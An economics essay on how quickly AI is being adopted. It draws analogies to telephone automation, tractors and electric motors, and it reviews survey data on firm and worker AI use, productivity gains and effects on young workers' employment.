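Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why automating one task can be worse than automating none. Suppose that billing a call involves two tasks, the billing itself and the switching. The cost is $100, minus $10 for each automated task and another $15 if the tasks match, meaning both are manual or both are automated. The all-manual system costs $85. If the firm automates only the switching, the cost rises to $90, so the firm loses money even if the machine is free. If it automates both, the cost falls to $65. In general, automating switching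 alone raises costs whenever β, the value of a match, is greater than α/2, where α is the saving from automating both tasks.

This supports Williams's view that firms must reorganise to benefit, but only for tasks that are tied to many others. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics spread quickly because farmers and doctors could use them without changing much else. AI can do both kinds of task. A bank can fairly easily add software that flags suspicious payments, while a hospital that wants a machine to diagnose patients may have to rethink who does what.

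The later decades of delay had more to do with the size of towns. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, and one with 10,000 has almost 50 million. Manual switching therefore became much harder as exchanges grew, and machines saved the most in big cities. By 1940 AT&T and other companies had brought dial service to 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study, 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of smaller ones. Santa Catalina had about 2,000 people. Software rented over the internet has no close equivalent to the cost of equipping each small exchange, though every firm still has to spend something on setting it up.

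Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that monopoly or regulation caused AT&T's delay. Regulators limited the company's return on its capital, so buying machines gave it grounds for raising prices. Automation was also slow abroad, taking from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But the state ran the telephones in both countries, so their records don't show what competition would have done. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed AT&T down by dividing its market, and they cite a finding that cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns. However, a few of AT&T's small rivals adopted Strowger's machine before AT&T did, often in rural places where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night. That fits Williams's idea that simpler firms move sooner.

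### Waiting for a better tractor

AT&T may have been right to wait, and farmers may have been too. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, modelled American farming from 1910 to 1960, assuming that nothing stopped farmers from buying a tractor once it was profitable. Tractors still spread slowly in the model, much as they did in reality. They kept improving throughout the period, and horses, which needed more labour, became less profitable than tractors only when wages rose. The slow spread is therefore not evidence that farmers were reluctant, though some may still have been unable to get a loan or judge a tractor well.

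Early tractors were also useless for much of the work on many farms. Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (2017) separates the delay in reaching more farms from the delay in making tractors useful for more jobs. Rinehart (2026), in *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, recounts that tractors spread through the Wheat Belt in the late 1910s but took another two decades to reach the Corn Belt. Versatile, affordable models such as the Farmall brought them there. So the 4% of farms with a tractor in 1920 is a share of all farms, including many that no tractor yet suited. Rinehart thinks AI is now at the Wheat Belt stage. The comparison is imperfect, because a language model can already attempt some task in almost any office, and much of what Rinehart says is missing is clean data and redesigned work.

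Ramani and Williams gave cost as another reason for firms to wait. In 2023 a complex query to the best version of ChatGPT could cost $1–2, so 20 queries an hour would cost more than the median American hourly wage. They expected the price to fall but thought this could take years.

Rapid improvement in a technology can make waiting to buy it more attractive. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 today, will cost $60,000 next year and saves its owner $30,000 a year. A buyer who waits a year gives up $30,000 and saves $40,000, so waiting pays. If the price will fall only to $80,000, it is better to buy now. A firm that rents AI by the month has little reason to wait, since it can move to the next model when it comes out. It has more reason to put off reorganising, because procedures designed around one model's mistakes may be useless a year later. Fast progress could therefore lead firms to try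 AI early but delay reorganising their work around it.

If firms are waiting for AI to get better and cheaper, adoption should jump once it is clearly profitable, though we can't infer much about how long that will take from the decades that tractors took to spread. If managers are protecting their departments, adoption will stay low even when the savings are obvious. Hsu's call centres were still turning down software at a tenth of the cost in 2025, which suggests that managers are protecting their departments, provided that his figures are right and the software works as well as he says.

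## Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

AI has improved since Williams's interview of March 2025, so if firms were only waiting for it to get better, they now have less reason to wait. As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, was proved with AI assistance in November. It is less clear how well the models do office work. Also in November, the research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work.

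Capability also differs from adoption and output. In a presentation at the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan matches each stage a technology passes through to a different kind of evidence. Benchmarks test what a model can do, surveys count early adopters, and economic indicators reflect the last stage, when people and firms adapt.

### The wires are already in place

Andrew McAfee of MIT made the case for faster spread while he was a visiting fellow at Google, which sells AI. McAfee (2024), in *Generally Faster*, argues that earlier technologies had to wait for roads or electrical networks, whereas anyone with an internet connection can use a new model as soon as its maker releases it. People can talk to it in ordinary language, so they need little training. Modern software also comes in standard parts, so programmers can more easily connect a model to a firm's existing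 systems.

This addresses the wait for cheap electricity, but not the time factories needed to reorganise. McAfee agrees that the greatest benefits will come from redesigning whole organisations, and expects this to be quick by historical standards. His evidence is mostly about single tasks. In one call centre, for example, staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, quotes McAfee's argument and rejects it in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* on Overcoming Bias, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology. He says that adding economic value with AI takes a lot more than language and an internet connection. In the late 1990s, internet enthusiasts told sceptical economists that they "didn't get it", but the internet took much longer to have big effects than the enthusiasts had predicted. Hanson expects AI to take decades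 to noticeably change GDP growth or the share of people in work.

Hanson adds that he is not following the technical details this time and does not need to. His forecast would therefore be much the same whether the models were mediocre or excellent. Ignoring those details is a sensible way to predict an average general-purpose technology, but it makes an unusual one hard to notice.

### Workers moved before their employers

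The best evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast is its use at work. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. They modelled their questions on a 1984 government survey that asked employed people whether they directly used a computer for their job. About 27% of workers used generative AI for their job in 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, compared with 25% who used a computer in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer.

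Bick and colleagues surveyed a commercial online panel, which might attract people who like new software, but they weighted the answers to match official data, and a second survey with a different panel gave very similar results. In the early version of their study, they said generative AI was being adopted at work as fast as the computer had been. In the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they say it is being adopted faster. The difference is larger outside work. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40% of adults had used generative AI by August 2024, whereas the internet had reached 20% after two years.

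The starting dates are debatable, since language models were on sale before ChatGPT, but using earlier dates for both technologies would make AI look even faster, because businesses had been buying computers since the 1950s. The definition of use is a bigger weakness in the comparison. A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, and trying one costs almost nothing.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes AI as a tool whose spread is likely to be slow and uncertain, like that of earlier technologies. In the World Bank presentation, Narayanan compared the 40% of adults who used generative AI with the 0.5–3.5% of working hours in which they used it. If AI cuts the time a task takes by a quarter, that much use raises labour productivity by only about 0.1–0.9%.

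According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), an update by the same team, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. Yet under 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

In the Brookings podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026), Alexander Bick said that AI users spend a little over three hours a week with it and save almost two. He put the share of American workers using it at 43% in early 2026. Assuming a 40-hour week, American workers as a whole spend about 3% of their working hours using AI and save about 2%. The saving in late 2024 was 1.4%.

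Some six years after electric motors first drove machinery in American factories, they supplied well under half of 1% of the power used there. AI seems to be spreading faster than that, even when measured by how much people use it, though the comparison is rough because AI use is measured in hours of work and motor use in horsepower.

Employers still influence whether their workers use AI. Adam Blandin said on the same podcast that differences in the mix of workers and firms explain between a third and a half of the gap in adoption between America and Europe. Most of the rest reflects whether firms provide AI tools and encourage people to use them. Employers also decide how the time saved by AI is used. That time raises output only if somebody fills it with useful work, which is close to Williams's point that businesses, not consumers, drive productivity growth.

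### Could AI do the reorganising itself?

Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, a language model can write the software that joins two systems, tidy up old records or draft a new procedure. McAfee describes a group of business-school professors who were building an online game. They had an AI system play the part of a student, suggest improvements and make prototype pages, which it revised while they met to discuss them. The work took a day instead of the usual week or two.

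One reader of Hanson's post thought that AI might eventually re-engineer business processes, but that this was "a long way off". That now looks wrong about the programming. It is more convincing about the rest of the job, because someone must still decide which department shrinks and who takes the blame for a mistake. Hsu's call-centre managers, for example, had enough code but stood to lose their staff.

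Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found AI adoption "widespread but shallow at most firms", mostly through subscriptions. The typical firm had hardly increased its capital per worker. That could mean that firms have not begun to reorganise, although rearranging staff without buying equipment would not raise capital per worker either.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, makes a more radical argument, which could hold even if ordinary firms adopt AI as slowly as Williams thinks. AI that automates research could speed up growth directly. The supply of new ideas normally depends on the number of researchers, which grows slowly. If AI can do research, its owners can add researchers by adding computers, and put some of them to work on improving AI. This is what Baily and Kane mean by an "invention in the method of invention". AI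 already does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so this is no longer only hypothetical.

The best reply comes from Chad Jones, an economist at Stanford, who argues that a project's slowest tasks limit its overall speed. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work on a project instantaneous and leaves the rest as slow as before. The project then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. It goes twice as fast if AI does half of the work, ten times as fast if AI does 90%, and a hundred times as fast if AI does 99%. The drug regulator's work in Cowen's example would be one of the remaining slow tasks.

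The formula partly supports each side. Under it, very capable AI might change the pace of discovery only modestly for years, and automating the last few tasks could then change it enormously. A slow start would therefore not refute Korinek. The history of tractors and telephones also has little bearing on the question, because those machines did not do research.

### How many firms use AI?

In March 2025 Williams told Hsu that Census Bureau surveys showed the share of American firms using AI had risen from 4–5% in September 2023 to about 7%. His starting figure was a little high. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives 3.7% for September 2023, so the share had nearly doubled in 18 months. It reached about 10% by late 2025.

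Growth in AI use did seem to falter along the way. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reproduces a chart from the investment firm Apollo that shows use among firms with at least 250 employees falling from about 14% in July 2025 to 12% in August. In November The Economist judged that business adoption looked flimsy.

That month the bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". Under the old wording, a bakery that used AI only for advertising could truthfully answer no. The measured share jumped to about 18% with the new wording, so comparing Williams's 7% with a figure from 2026 exaggerates the growth.

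Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a table of the bureau's results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a matching range of 17–20% for December to May. The share among large firms also recovered from its apparent dip, rising from around 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, according to Willison's averages.

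The bureau reworded the question again in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The new wording made little difference. The next two readings were 24.2% and, on 1 November, 25.0%.

If the share of American firms using AI kept rising by about eight percentage points a year, as it did between November 2025 and October 2026, it would reach half by the autumn of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT appeared. Electricity and information technology each took about 30 years to reach 50%, by Michael Webb's count. This comparison makes AI's spread look relatively faster than it is, because a firm counts as a user if it used AI at all in the previous two weeks, whereas the electric motor passed 50% in the 1920s as a share of all factory power.

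Firms are also getting better at predicting their own use of AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper summarised by the news site TechInformed, compared firms' plans with what they did. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' plans implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were by then. Firms now seem less likely to put off their plans to use AI.

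Other surveys give far higher figures for the same country at almost the same time.

| Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, each counted once | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% |
| Firms, weighted by employment | The same | 32% |
| Workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Senior executives | Any of a list of technologies, from text generation to robotics | 78% |

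*Use of AI in America around the end of 2025. The firm figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the workers' figure from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and the executives' figure from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*.*

Part of the gap arises because most American firms are very small, and a restaurant with four employees counts for as much in the first row as a bank with 100,000. Workers may also use chatbots without telling anyone. In a 2023 survey that McAfee cites, 55% of people who used generative AI at work had used tools their employer had not approved. The person who fills in the Census form may not know about this use, or may not think it counts.

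Executives had a long list of technologies to choose from, and some may have wanted to seem up to date. It is also unclear what their 78% measures. Yotzov and colleagues describe it as a share of firms, but according to TechInformed, a Federal Reserve staff note describes it as the share of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI. If it is a share of the labour force, the comparable Census figure is 32%, not 18%.

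The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. That figure appears to be based on data from Ramp, a payments company, whose index stood at 55.9% that month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The index covers only businesses in Ramp's own transactions, which may not be typical.

### Output and jobs

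Williams also said in March 2025 that AI had not yet affected jobs or productivity. Yotzov and colleagues found much the same when they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in America, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw none on employment. Across all the firms, AI had raised sales per employee by an average of 0.29%. The executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

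They expected a larger gain over the next three years, of 1.4% across the four countries. The Americans predicted about 2.3%, or roughly three-quarters of a percentage point a year, which is somewhat more than Cowen's half a point but far from explosive growth. The same panels have predicted their own sales and hiring well, but those predictions looked only a year ahead and did not cover the effects of a new technology.

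Comparisons between industries suggest a larger effect. On the Brookings podcast, Bick said that in industries where adoption was ten percentage points higher, productivity had grown by 2–5 percentage points more since 2022, after allowing for each industry's usual growth and for national trends. Time savings alone could hardly produce this, because if ten more workers in every hundred each saved two hours of a 40-hour week, output would rise by only about 0.5%. Either AI helps in ways that workers do not count as saved time, or industries whose productivity growth was speeding up for other reasons also adopted AI more. Bick stressed that the figures are correlations.

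The national figures are just as hard to interpret. In February 2026 The Economist saw no AI productivity boom. In March the economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of one in a big upward revision to American productivity. By May The Economist was also reporting a surge in productivity, but said AI had little to do with it. As a rough check, if AI was saving about 2% of working hours in early 2026, up from 1.4% in late 2024, the extra saving would add about half a point a year to productivity growth, even if workers used all the saved time productively. A surge much bigger than that probably had other causes as well.

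The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI changed their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% said it had made no difference, 2.3% said it had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, although far fewer firms used AI then.

Young workers are the clearest exception. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that generative AI had cut the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the most exposed occupations, after allowing for other changes at their firms. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* put the gap between young people in the most exposed jobs and their peers at 19%. Firms can cut junior hiring without dismissing anyone. British executives who expected AI to shrink their workforce thought about two-thirds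 of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

The Economist was undecided about what might follow. In May 2026 it published both a short history of job scares and a leader, its unsigned editorial, warning that history might be a poor guide. Neither article names Williams. The Economist listed heavy job losses in many industries among the things that would break the historical pattern. A shortage of openings for young people in the most exposed occupations is still a long way from that.
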